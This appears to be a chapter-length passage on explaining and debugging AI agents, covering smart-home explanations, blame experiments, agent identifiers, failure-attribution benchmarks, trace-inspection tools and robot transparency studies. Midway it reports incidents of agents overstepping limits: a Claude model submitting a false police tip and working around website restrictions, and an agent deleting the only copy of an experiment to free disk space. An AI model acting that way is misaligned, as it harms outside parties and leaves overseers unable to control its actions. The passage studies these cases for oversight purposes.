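Some of the prototypes that Bellotti and colleagues discuss had the kind of marks described above. Digital Voices let devices communicate through audible sound, so people nearby could hear which ones were responding. A video system at a research laboratory put a monitor next to each camera in public areas, so people who saw themselves on it knew they were on camera. But Conference Assistant tracked where people were and told other attendees, without giving any sign that it was doing so.

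The five questions all start with a person who is trying to use or avoid a system, whereas event attribution starts with an effect that perhaps nobody in the room asked for. The question "Is it doing the right thing?" makes sense only if the person already knows what "it" is.

### Living with a learning thermostat

The best field evidence comes from a much simpler agent, the Nest thermostat. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the first version. Ten households also kept diaries for three weeks. The thermostat built a schedule from the temperatures people chose. Its Auto-Away function changed the temperature when the sensor had detected no movement for about two hours.

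One man was working at home when the room grew warm. He didn't know why until he checked the thermostat and found it at about 80 degrees Fahrenheit, because its Auto-Away function had classified him as out. He turned the function off but still walked past the sensor every hour for the next six hours, in case it mattered. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day in his empty home, and he regretted turning Auto-Away off.

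Failures to act were harder to notice. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed at least once to start while everyone was out. One participant discovered only after several days, in the hottest week, that it had stopped working.

Participants also had trouble telling whether they had caused a problem themselves. One deleted some temporary settings from his schedule, after which the thermostat stopped learning. He didn't know what had happened but decided it was "probably my fault". Another thought he had stopped Auto-Away from working by telling it too often that he was at home. Months later, he concluded that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. Yang and Newman don't establish whether either man was right, and neither man could find out. An action could also have unintended effects later. One family turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter, and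 the thermostat treated this as something they wanted every day.

The study can't show how common such confusion is, because it covered a small group of volunteers using an early product that didn't explain its behaviour. But most participants were technically skilled, and several were software developers. They also knew which device controlled the temperature, whereas people in a smart room may not know which of several devices caused a change.

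### Explaining automated events

*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) uses an office television that keeps muting itself as its main example. Bob has set a rule that mutes the kitchen television during meetings in nearby rooms. Alice tries to play music on it over lunch, but it goes silent each time she unmutes it. Bob sees this happen but doesn't realise that his rule is the cause, because he doesn't know about the meeting next door. On another day, the television goes silent while Dana, a visitor, is alone in the kitchen.

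SmartEx finds the rule that caused the event and then chooses what to tell each person. Bob knows the rule, so he only needs to hear that a meeting is under way and the television is on. Alice also needs to hear what the rule is. SmartEx tells Dana that a rule Bob set has muted the television, but not that the meeting triggered it. This is reasonable for a visitor, but it would not help her predict when the sound will return.

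Sadeghi and colleagues built the software and ran it on scenarios like this one. The software depends on finding a rule, but Mr. Jones's actions come from probabilities and plans, so an explanation would have to trace them through the kind of provenance graph described earlier.

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, extended SmartEx to explain what would have led to a different outcome. Their system compares what happened (the *fact*) with what the user expected (the *foil*). It then looks for a small change that would have produced the foil, preferring changes the user can make. It covers unwanted events, expected events that didn't happen, and events that differ from the expected one.

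In one example, Alice finds a lamp on and wants it off. One rule keeps it on after 5 p.m. and another keeps it on after sunset. Removing either rule alone would not change the outcome, as with the two pedestrians crossing side by side. A third rule turns the lamp off when the room is empty, so the paper's explanation is "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty".

This explanation is false given the priorities printed in the example. The empty-room rule has priority 3 and the others have priorities 4 and 2, so one of them would override it whether higher or lower numbers take precedence. This may be only a slip in the example. A system could catch such mistakes by rerunning its rules with the proposed change before showing the explanation. Even a correct version would help Alice little, because she wants the room dark while she is in it.

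Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in a home and an office, each with a causal explanation ("because") and a counterfactual one ("would have been, if"). Participants did not clearly favour either type. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 versus 2.94) but the content of both types about equally (3.53 for causal and 3.65 for counterfactual). They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something.

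In the scene most like the silent alarm, a speaker stayed off. The causal explanation was that no rule had run, which is true of nearly every device at nearly every moment. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would be on if there were no meeting. When an agent has done nothing, only a counterfactual explanation is likely to be very informative.

The study measured which explanations people liked but didn't test whether they identified causes correctly, and the researchers told participants beforehand that every explanation was true. Receiving an explanation can also make people feel less in control. *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting*, which included an online experiment with 452 people, found this effect with home lighting, even though people generally liked the idea of explanations. Perhaps an explanation reminds them that something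 else is making the decisions.

### Credit and blame

People who agree about what an agent did may still disagree about who deserves the blame, and the display might influence their judgement. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) summarises earlier research as showing that people give a more transparent robot less credit and blame, and give more to the humans involved. Wortham and colleagues welcome this because it keeps attention on what people can do.

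The original experiment, *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), does not support that summary. It varied how autonomous a robot was and whether the robot explained its behaviour. When the robot explained itself, participants blamed the other people involved less, but they did not blame the robot less. When the robot was more autonomous, they gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and other people less. So there is little reason to expect a display like Mr. Jones's to move blame from the agent to the people around it.

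The effect of autonomy has more support. In an experiment described by NC State, participants usually blamed the robot for an error when told that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), 347 people judged an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more they blamed it and the less they blamed its user. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) found a similar trade-off across three studies with 628 people. When a human and a machine each acted independently, participants who blamed one more blamed the other less.

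These experiments mostly asked people to judge incidents described to them, and measured opinions rather than who was actually at fault. Still, they suggest that people could reach different verdicts from the same log depending on how a company describes its agent. Calling a screen the "mind of Mr. Jones" might lead people to blame the software more and the person who wrote the configuration file less. A display can reduce this risk by naming, next to each action, the person who approved it or set the rule behind it.

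### Agents that act under someone else's name

Software agents often work through a user's account. If an agent edits a shared document while logged in as Mishal, the document's history will list the change under her name. This is misleading because her name only identifies whose permission the agent used. Readers can't tell whether Mishal made the change herself, asked for it or has never seen it.

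Labels on AI-written changes are the simplest remedy. Programmers already record an author for each change to shared code, and some coding agents, including Claude Code, can add a line that names the agent as co-author. But anyone can delete this label, and it doesn't show which lines the programmer later rewrote or which changes the agent added on its own.

An *agent identifier* is a code that accompanies each request an agent sends to another system. It could specify the agent, its version, the run and whoever the agent is acting for. A website's owner could then tell an agent from a person, and the agent's operator could use the run number to find the trace. The software that runs the agent should attach the identifier, because a model that composes its own requests might leave it out. The identifier also needs a digital signature so that others can't copy it. Even then, a request without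 an identifier might come from a person or from an agent whose operator doesn't use identifiers. To protect the user's privacy, the identifier could be a random number that only the operator can connect to a name.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more broadly how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

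The model submitted the tip without anyone intending it to, so the tip would presumably not have existed without the model. Responsibility is a separate matter, because Anthropic was running the model and the complaint about the delay concerns what the company did or failed to do afterwards. An identifier on the form would have let the police recognise the sender in July and report the tip to Anthropic. An action record could also have shortened the delay, but only if a person or a program had been checking it for submissions to outside websites.

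### Which step caused the failure?

When a run fails, someone has to use the trace to find where it went wrong. Researchers call this *failure attribution* and have built benchmarks for it. A judge, usually a language model, reads the trace and names the agent and the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge picks the right step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which the chosen step belongs to the right agent, which is easier to achieve because one agent may take many steps.

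Accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure can be much higher than accuracy in identifying the step responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 53.5 percent agent accuracy and 19.0 percent step accuracy for direct screening by a language model on the hand-crafted part of the Who&When benchmark.

Benchmarks also disagree about what the "right" step is. *ReCast* (2026) explains how the builders of a larger successor, Who&When Pro, took runs that had succeeded, injected one error into each and kept those that then failed. The labelled step is the one with the injected error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of natural failures called TraceElephant, instead looks for the point of no return:

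t* = the earliest step t after which every feasible continuation fails

Suppose an agent writes down Tuesday instead of Thursday at step 3, skips a calendar check at step 7, and sends invitations it can't withdraw at step 9. If a researcher had injected the wrong day, the cause would be step 3. Under the second definition, the cause would be step 9, because the agent could still have noticed the mistake before then. A developer who wants to prevent the mistake needs to know about step 3, while one who wants to add a last check before sending needs to know about step 9.

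The table gives recent scores. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program of the same name, trained separately on labelled failures from each benchmark. The language models had no such training, and their scores come from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). In AFTraj, the judge reads a run turn by turn and has to raise its first alarm at the correct turn.

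| Failures | Judge | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Injected: 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| Injected: 311 of those runs | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% |
| Injected: the same 311 runs | Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% |
| Injected: the same 311 runs | o3 | 56.3% |
| Natural: 218 runs from TraceElephant | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| Natural: 55 runs from AFTraj | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% |
| Natural: the same 55 runs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% |

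The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than the language models listed here. RecordRoute's drop from 90.9 to 27.1 percent is partly due to run length, since Who&When Pro runs have about six records each and TraceElephant runs have about 27. Injected errors may also be easy to spot for the wrong reasons.

Xu and Gao tested this on the 311 runs, in which an agent plays a household text game. A simple classifier found the error in all 311, though it read each step without seeing the task or any other step. It therefore could not have checked whether a step contradicted an earlier one, for example by claiming to have found a book that wasn't there. In 310 runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the faulty step because of how the builders had injected the error, so the stopping point revealed where the error was. Small language models trained on these labels scored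 almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most nine points. RecordRoute also works from patterns of words and characters, so some of its success on injected errors may have a similar explanation.

A natural failure may have no single step that caused it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1 percent of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, have a decisive step that a replay can verify. With the same agent, the share ranged from 36.4 percent in one domain to 2.3 percent in another. In a separate set of 143 traces, annotators had marked more than one error in 81.1 percent, with an average of about four. A display that highlights only one step would often give a false impression of certainty. Showing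 several candidates and marking any that a replay has confirmed would be more accurate.

The cause may also lie outside the agent. A booking can fail because the calendar service was down, even if every step the agent took was sensible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the environment and the software that scores the run before blaming the agent. One check is to rerun the same item under test with a controlled change to the agent, the surrounding software or the environment, and see whether the failure stays with that item. The paper also separates the automated verdict from the final one, which a person must sign.

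## Finding faults with the display

When Mr. Jones puts tour slides on the wall during a merger discussion, everyone in the room can see that something has gone wrong, but they don't yet know whether to replace a microphone, retrain the face recogniser or edit the configuration file. *Debugging* here means finding the first layer or step at which the agent went wrong. Noticing that the outcome is wrong is a separate task and can be harder.

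*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved, so the score gave nobody a reason to read the trace, where the faulty step is easy to identify.

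Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. It makes sense to judge each layer the same way, by the information it received. If face recognition mistakes Jeff for Ana, who leads the tours, the agent's belief that there is a tour is false but reasonable, so the fault is in face recognition.

### Working up through the layers

With a layered display, a developer can start at the bottom by comparing the camera pictures and the transcript with what is happening in the room. She then moves up one layer at a time, checking whether the content matches the world and whether it follows from the layer below and any stored knowledge the agent used, until she finds a mismatch.

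| | Follows from the layer below | Doesn't follow from the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the world | No fault so far | Right by luck, so likely to fail another time |
| Doesn't match the world | The error came from a lower layer or from stored knowledge | The fault is in this layer |

Someone who starts from a wrong belief at the top can use the same table to work downwards.

When an agent takes many steps, the developer must find the step where the fault occurred before she can find the layer. If everything was still correct at step 100 of 200, the fault came later, and about eight such checks, each halving the steps left to search, are enough to find it. This method assumes that errors persist, but agents sometimes recover. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents went on to solve the task after a first mistake 30.5 percent of the time.

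### When the first mismatch is not enough

Faults can interact. If the microphone is dead and the configuration file wrongly requires a lawyer, replacing the microphone will not bring up the merger meeting, and the developer must start again from the bottom. Faults can also occur between layers. Suppose face recognition rates Ana at 55 percent and Jeff at 45 percent, but passes on only the name "Ana". The percentages may be reasonable for a blurred picture, and a tour may be a reasonable conclusion from the name, so each layer looks fine when checked alone.

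A failure may also have no single decisive step. On τ-bench, Rahman and colleagues found no such step in about 43 percent of failed runs, because the failure had built up gradually.

An agent's actions also change its later inputs. Once the tour slides are on the wall, Mishal and Jeff may start talking about them. If a developer looks at the display then, the pictures, transcript, names and task will all agree, because the agent's mistake changed what it saw and heard. To find the mistake, she has to go back to the moment before the slides appeared. Language-model agents have the same problem with their own files and commands. In software engineering runs, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0 percent of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4 percent after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands, were the most common kind of mistake, but only 35 percent of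 them were new. The rest followed from something earlier, so the error a reader notices is usually not where the problem started.

Finally, the fault may have left no record. If nobody saved the sentence that tipped the agent towards a tour, the developer can't check it, and Mishal and Jeff won't repeat the conversation exactly.

### Drawing a robot's beliefs in the space around it

Comparing a layer with the world is easier when both are in the same place. In *MAR-CPS*, Vian, Surati and colleagues present an MIT laboratory system that puts them together for robots and drones. According to Vice's *Here's What Your Robot Is Thinking When It Slams into a Wall*, it projects a virtual landscape onto the floor and draws the robots' beliefs on top. Green circles mark the area each robot can perceive, arrows mark the directions it might take, and flashes show when robots communicate. Previously,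 researchers ran a simulation beside the real test and had no direct way to see why a robot did something the simulation didn't.

Omidshafiei, Agha-Mohammadi and colleagues (2016) present the system as an aid to testing hardware and algorithms. Shayegan Omidshafiei, one of its designers, told Vice that they could look at the floor and immediately understand a robot's decision. That may well be true for the people who built it, but his remark doesn't compare developers who had the projections with developers who didn't.

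*SENSAR* (Cleaver, Muhammad and colleagues, 2020) used a phone, tablet or headset instead of a projector. The user points the device at the robot and sees data drawn over the camera picture. Red markers show where the laser scanner has detected a surface, yellow markers show the planned path, and pink markers show where the robot might be on its map. A yellow figure appears wherever the software has detected a pair of human legs. If the software had mistaken chair legs for a person's, the user would see the figure at the chair.

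In one demonstration, the robot drove into a wall. At that moment, the display showed a path turning right and no red markers on the wall. The path would have been sensible if there had been no wall, so the fault was in the scanner. With a working scanner, the markers lined the wall and the robot drove past it.

This is the simplest form of the layer-by-layer procedure, but the drawing can add another fault. SENSAR locates the robot by tracking a target image, so a tracking error could make correct readings appear in the wrong place. Cleaver and colleagues demonstrated the system but did not test whether it helped developers find faults.

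### Inspectors for beliefs, goals and plans

Some programmers write agents directly in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, so an inspector can display the same stored values that the program reads.

Active Components' *Introspector*, a tool for the Jadex agent platform, has separate panels for beliefs, goals and plans. Finished plans and abandoned goals can stay on the screen, marked as removed, because their final state may explain a failure. A developer can also change a belief while the agent is running, so she can do the kind of intervention test described earlier. The panel with an item's details does not refresh itself, so she may be looking at an old value.

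The Introspector can also pause the agent and run it one step at a time. In its most detailed mode, it splits the choice of a plan into finding the plans that could apply, selecting among them and scheduling the result. Suppose an agent never runs its plan for opening the acquisitions application. If the plan is not among those that could apply, the developer should check its conditions and the beliefs they depend on. If it is among them but the agent selects another plan, the fault is in the selection.

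Knowing which stage failed doesn't identify the faulty line of code. In *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2016) therefore built a debugger that steps through the program's code as well as the agent's decision cycle. Programmers who evaluated it preferred it, though their preference is weaker evidence than a count of the faults they found would be. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* deals with missing records by storing every run, because running an agent again often doesn't reproduce the fault.

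Other researchers let the developer ask a question instead of searching the panels. *Debugging is explaining* proposes answering "why?" from such an agent's beliefs and goals and from the rules of its program, which together determine its behaviour. *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) formally defines both "why?" and "why not?". "Why not?" is especially useful when a plan never ran, because there is no event to click on. Winikoff cites earlier work by Ko and Myers in which such questions greatly helped people debug ordinary programs, but illustrates the version for agents with a scenario instead of testing it with users.

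### Tests on people reading agents' traces

The better evidence comes from language-model agents, whose traces are so long that developers need help with them. Researchers tested four tools in 2026 by comparing people who used them with people who used something plainer.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of actions, with failed ones in red. They compared it with the plain terminal log of OpenCode, the agent it is built on. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) present an interface of the same name that splits a run into an activity feed, a timeline, files and terminal output. They compared it with an existing dashboard that had the same kinds of information.

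*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger that can pause a coding agent and shows how each step changed the code. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organises the work of a team of agents into plans, the actions in each plan and the detailed log of each action. Both studies used the logs as the baseline.

| Tool | People | Agent runs | Measure | With the tool | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
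| VibeTrace | 20 | 10 | Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| VibeTrace | 20 | 10 | Time per question | 44.0 s | 99.7 s |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 4 | Correct answers | 93% | 80% |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 4 | Time per question | 90 s | 145 s |
| AgentStepper | 12 | 1 | Score for understanding the run | 67% | 64% |
| AgentStepper | 11 | 2 | Bugs identified | 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 12 attempts |
| DiLLS | 12 | 4 | Failures reported per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |

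Only some of these measures concern debugging. VibeTrace's participants answered one multiple-choice question about each run, and the questions covered understanding, locating errors and finding root causes. The 95 percent figure therefore covers more than locating faults, and people debugging a real failure don't have a list of possible answers to choose from. In the AgentGUI study, only about a fifth of the questions were about debugging. The researchers also told participants where in each interface to look, so the study mainly measured how quickly people could read off information.

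AgentStepper's users understood the run hardly any better than people with logs, but they were much better at finding bugs. In one task, the agent's attempted repair never reached the code, although the tool had returned a success message. The log contained that message, so reading the log carefully would not have been enough. AgentStepper showed that the files had not changed, so participants could check the message against the files.

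The three layers of DiLLS are levels of summary, not stages of processing. They especially helped people notice skipped actions and bad plans, which are hard to see in a log of single operations. Participants also felt more confident with DiLLS, rating their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.42 with the logs. However, Sheng and colleagues counted the failures people reported and had no list of correct answers to check them against. All three people who examined a case agreed on 58 percent of the failures found with DiLLS, compared with 20 percent of those found with the logs. They may have agreed because the failures were real, or because DiLLS had marked the same actions as failed for everyone.

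A failure marked on the display may be harmless, or it may result from an earlier fault. One VibeTrace user asked an agent to research two interface designs and make a web page about them. The page never appeared, and the trace graph showed three failures as red nodes. The first was a search service's rate limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two were an overlong command and an invalid tool call, and both happened because the agent had been set up without a tool for writing files. The user learned this from a summary at the end of the run, so the case is weaker evidence for the graph's value than it seems.

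### What eight or twenty people can show

Small studies can detect a large effect if nearly everyone experiences it. Zhao and colleagues compared each person's average time in the two interfaces. If the interfaces were equally good, each of the eight differences could as easily have gone the other way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. An average difference as large as the observed one occurs in six of them, so p = 6/256, or 0.023. For questions about how the agent had spent its time, p was 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight people, so all eight must have been faster with AgentGUI.

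The accuracy result was also statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker because one participant scored only 50 percent with the baseline. Leaving out that score would raise the baseline average from 80 to about 84 percent. We can reasonably conclude that people answered faster without becoming less accurate, but the size of any gain in accuracy is very uncertain.

AgentStepper's bug results are less impressive than they look. For each of the two bugs, three of the five people with the debugger succeeded, compared with one of the six with logs. Even if the same four people would have succeeded with either tool, a random split into groups of five and six would put at least three of them in the debugger group about one time in five. Hutter and Pradel report the difference as statistically significant, and its appearance for both bugs makes it more believable, but a larger study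 could easily find a much smaller effect.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of people. VibeTrace's 20 participants gave 100 answers with each display, but all were about the same ten traces, which the tool's developers had chosen. Twenty more participants would make the averages for those traces more precise but wouldn't show whether the tool helps with other faults. Many participants in these studies were students or researchers looking at agents they hadn't built. A developer who knows her agent might need less help, or might overlook a fault in a part she trusts.

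An even smaller study can still improve a design. In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers to try a graph that links an agent's thoughts, actions and results. Links can be labelled, for example as "misinterpretation" when the agent draws a wrong conclusion from a failed test. Participants found runs easier to scan in the graph than in raw logs, but their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. They asked for short summaries on the nodes, which is useful feedback whatever the tool's average effect.

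### Models that search for the fault

A developer can also have a language model do the search, as in the failure attribution tests described earlier. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Most of the traces come from agents answering research questions, and 31 come from an agent repairing software. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on these traces, first reading each one in a single pass and then working inside a system called Sauron. Sauron looks up parts of the trace as needed and checks each claim against its source before using it. The table shows the results.

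| Errors found | Single pass | Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| Research: right place | 55% | 73% |
| Research: right place and type | 22% | 44% |
| Software: right place | 21% | 43% |
| Software: right place and type | 4% | 10% |

Published TRAIL scores are not always comparable. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report scores of 82.3 percent for locating errors in the research traces and 86.0 percent in the software traces. Their system, from the evaluation company Deepchecks, examines each step separately. They describe their measure as the share of flagged places that were right, while Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of marked errors that a system found. A system that flags few places could score well on the first measure and still miss most of the errors.

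TRAIL traces average almost six errors, and the judge has to list them all. In Traverse, a newer benchmark from Rahman and colleagues, models have to find the first mistake, which is closer to debugging. The best of six models found it in 26.8 percent of software engineering runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. The six included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which already have successors, so these figures may soon be out of date. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs, did better than far larger models, so the low scores were not due to model size.

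It is unclear from these studies whether people find an agent's mistakes better than models do. Two annotators working separately on Traverse agreed well on the location of the first mistake, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers graded the models against the annotators' labels and discarded runs on which people could not agree. Hutter and Pradel's participants, who had 12 minutes and a log, found the bug in only two of 12 attempts. A fair comparison would give people and models the same runs and a similar budget.

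Models also need to compare the trace with what the agent's actions actually did. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in agents' runs and scored each system by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. One kind of fault was an action that appeared to save something but changed nothing, like the repair that never reached the code. Sauron scored a perfect 1.00. Gandalf, a rival system, could read the full trace and inspect the files, but it didn't check one against the other and scored −0.10.

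A model that misses the exact step where an error occurred can still save a developer time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that its method came within five steps of the critical error in 72.8 percent of cases. A developer could read the predicted step and the five on either side, at most 11 steps, instead of the whole run, but would miss the error in more than a quarter of cases.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) tested how well people diagnose failures with a model's help. Technical participants identified the root cause 42 percent of the time from the raw trace, 68 percent with an explanation from a general language model, and 89 percent with a purpose-built display that combined a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes. For non-technical participants, the figures were 18, 52 and 76 percent. These averages don't separate people who checked the explanation against the trace from people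 who just repeated it, and the two groups would perform very differently when the explanation was wrong.

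## Understanding the agent and the situation

Someone debugging Mr. Jones can pause the agent and study its record for as long as she likes, but Mishal and Jeff are running a meeting, so the display helps them only if they can learn something from a glance. It could improve their mental model of the agent, for example by showing them that the agent acts when its confidence passes a threshold. It could also improve their awareness of the situation, which includes who has joined, what the group has decided and what the agent is doing.

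A person can understand the agent without understanding the situation, or the reverse. Jeff might learn from the task percentages that a single sentence can change the agent's top task, but miss Ana's arrival because he was watching the percentages. Mishal might read Ana's name in the list of people and know she is present, but still think the agent ignores everything except its own name. An experiment that tests one kind of understanding is therefore weak evidence about the other.

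### A robot with six drives

Some of the clearest evidence on mental models comes from R5, a small tracked robot that Wortham and colleagues programmed to search a space for people. Its software chooses among six *drives*, which are goals that each have a priority and a condition that activates them. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority.

| Drive | When it becomes active | What the robot does |
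|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Near an obstacle, once its priority has risen enough over time | Shuts down for a while to save the battery |
| Protect motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving so look | The robot is moving without scanning ahead | Scans for obstacles |
| Detect human | A heat sensor picks up what could be a person | Moves and flashes coloured lights |
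| Emergency avoid | An obstacle is close | Reverses and turns |
| Roam | Whenever the robot is awake | Drives around, avoiding obstacles |

Without this list, the robot's behaviour is puzzling. It stops beside a wall because it is asleep, but observers can't see that this is the reason. It flashes its lights to get people to move, because movement keeps triggering the heat sensor, which confirms that somebody is there.

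As the robot runs, its planner sends the status of every part of its plan over a wireless link. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a diagram and highlights the active parts. For the experiments, the researchers hid the lower levels of the plan, so viewers mainly saw the names of the six drives light up. Because the highlights come from the planner that controls the robot, this is one of the more faithful kinds of display.

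In the online study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot and a researcher. The video included the ABOD3 display for 23 of them. Everyone then answered questions in their own words, such as what the robot's task was and why its lights flashed. One researcher, who didn't know which video each person had seen, scored the answers for accuracy. In the second study, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The researchers turned the display on for some periods and off for others.

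| Measure | Online, no display | Online, display | Science centre, no display | Science centre, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

Accuracy rose by more than 80 percent in both studies, a statistically significant increase in each, although nobody had explained the display to the viewers. But people with the display still missed more than 2 of the 6 points on average. Some with degrees in science or engineering thought the robot was mapping the room in three dimensions, looking for certain colours or perhaps about to throw something into a bucket.

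People's own reports of how well they understood the robot did not reliably reflect this improvement. Online, the display made answers much more accurate but hardly changed how many people said they understood the robot's objective. At the science centre, both accuracy and reported understanding rose.

The researchers expected the display to make people less inclined to describe the robot as if it had a mind, but in the online study, the share who said it was thinking rose from 36 to 65 percent. Wortham and colleagues suggest that viewers were surprised by how many steps it takes to move around a room. The online increase was only just significant (p = 0.050), and the smaller rise at the science centre could easily be due to chance. Ratings of intelligence did not change significantly in either study. Neither study provides evidence that showing people how a robot works stops them from attributing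 thought to it.

Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from reading the drives' names. One drive is named "Detect Human", which nearly answers the question about the robot's task. A third group given a printed list of the drives would have shown how much the live highlighting added. The studies also did not measure whether people could predict the robot's next move, which would be a stricter test of their mental model.

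### Spoken drives and simulated plans

A screen is of little use to people who are looking elsewhere. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak about the behaviours it was selecting instead of displaying them. In their initial experiments, speech improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had. Speech lets people keep their eyes on the robot, but it would work badly in a meeting. An agent that announced every change in its beliefs would interrupt the people it was meant to help, and its microphones would pick up the announcements.

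In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) tested whether 93 people could predict if a robot's plans would succeed. Their software builds a simulated copy of a scene from the robot's map of the objects in it, then plays the robot's plan in the simulation. People saw the original map as a cloud of points in one condition and a video of the simulated plan in the other.

Some of the plans could be completed, and the question was whether they would produce the right result, such as a tower with its blocks in the requested order. Other plans contained an impossible step. In one, a one-armed robot picked up a mug before opening the fridge. Most people could do this, but the robot couldn't open the door because its only hand was full.

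PerceptTwin's simulation improved participants' predictions by up to 18 percent for plans with an impossible step, but the improvement for other plans was not statistically significant. The simulation could show an error message when a step was impossible, so participants did not always have to work out the problem themselves. PerceptTwin is therefore useful for checking plans, but these results don't show that people learned anything they could apply to the robot's next plan.

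Participants knew that the robot had one arm, but Gauthier and colleagues suspect that they still imagined "pick up" as a person would do it. If so, they didn't use what they knew when it mattered. A display that states a fact about an agent once may therefore help less than one that shows it at the relevant step.

### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

The standard account of situation awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, quote Endsley's 1988 definition, which begins with "the perception of elements in the environment" and adds comprehension of their meaning and projection of their status into the near future. In Mr. Jones's room, the three levels might look like this:

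1. *Perception*: Jeff notices that Ana has left.
2. *Comprehension*: he realises that nobody still in the room can approve a purchase.
3. *Projection*: he expects the group to postpone its decision.

If Jeff doesn't notice that Ana has left, he is unlikely to reach the other two levels. He could also notice and think nothing of it.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises research in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. If Mr. Jones fills in the table of companies, Mishal no longer has to look up each figure and may not notice that one of them is wrong. A display has to more than make up for this loss to leave her better informed than she would be without the agent.

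The agent is also part of the situation, because its next action can affect the meeting. Situation awareness therefore includes knowing that the agent, Mr. Jones, currently rates a tour as the most likely task. Knowing that Mr. Jones changes the wall screen whenever a task passes the threshold is part of a mental model. Mishal needs both kinds of knowledge to expect the tour slides.

### What an agent should show

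Jessie Chen and colleagues used Endsley's levels to propose what an agent should tell the people working with it. They call their proposal the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its three levels:

1. The agent's current state, goals and plans, to help people perceive what it is doing.
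2. Its reasoning and the constraints it considered, to help them comprehend why.
3. Its predictions, their uncertainty and the likelihood of success, to help them project what will happen.

The SAT levels are independent, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another. A designer can therefore show an agent's prediction without its reasons, though people then have less chance to correct it. Suppose Mr. Jones has ranked the companies on the assumption that the deal must close this year, but Mishal knows that the deadline no longer applies. If the screen shows only the ranking, she may not realise that it depends on the deadline. Chen and colleagues later extended the model to include information that people give the agent, such as Mishal's instruction to ignore the deadline.

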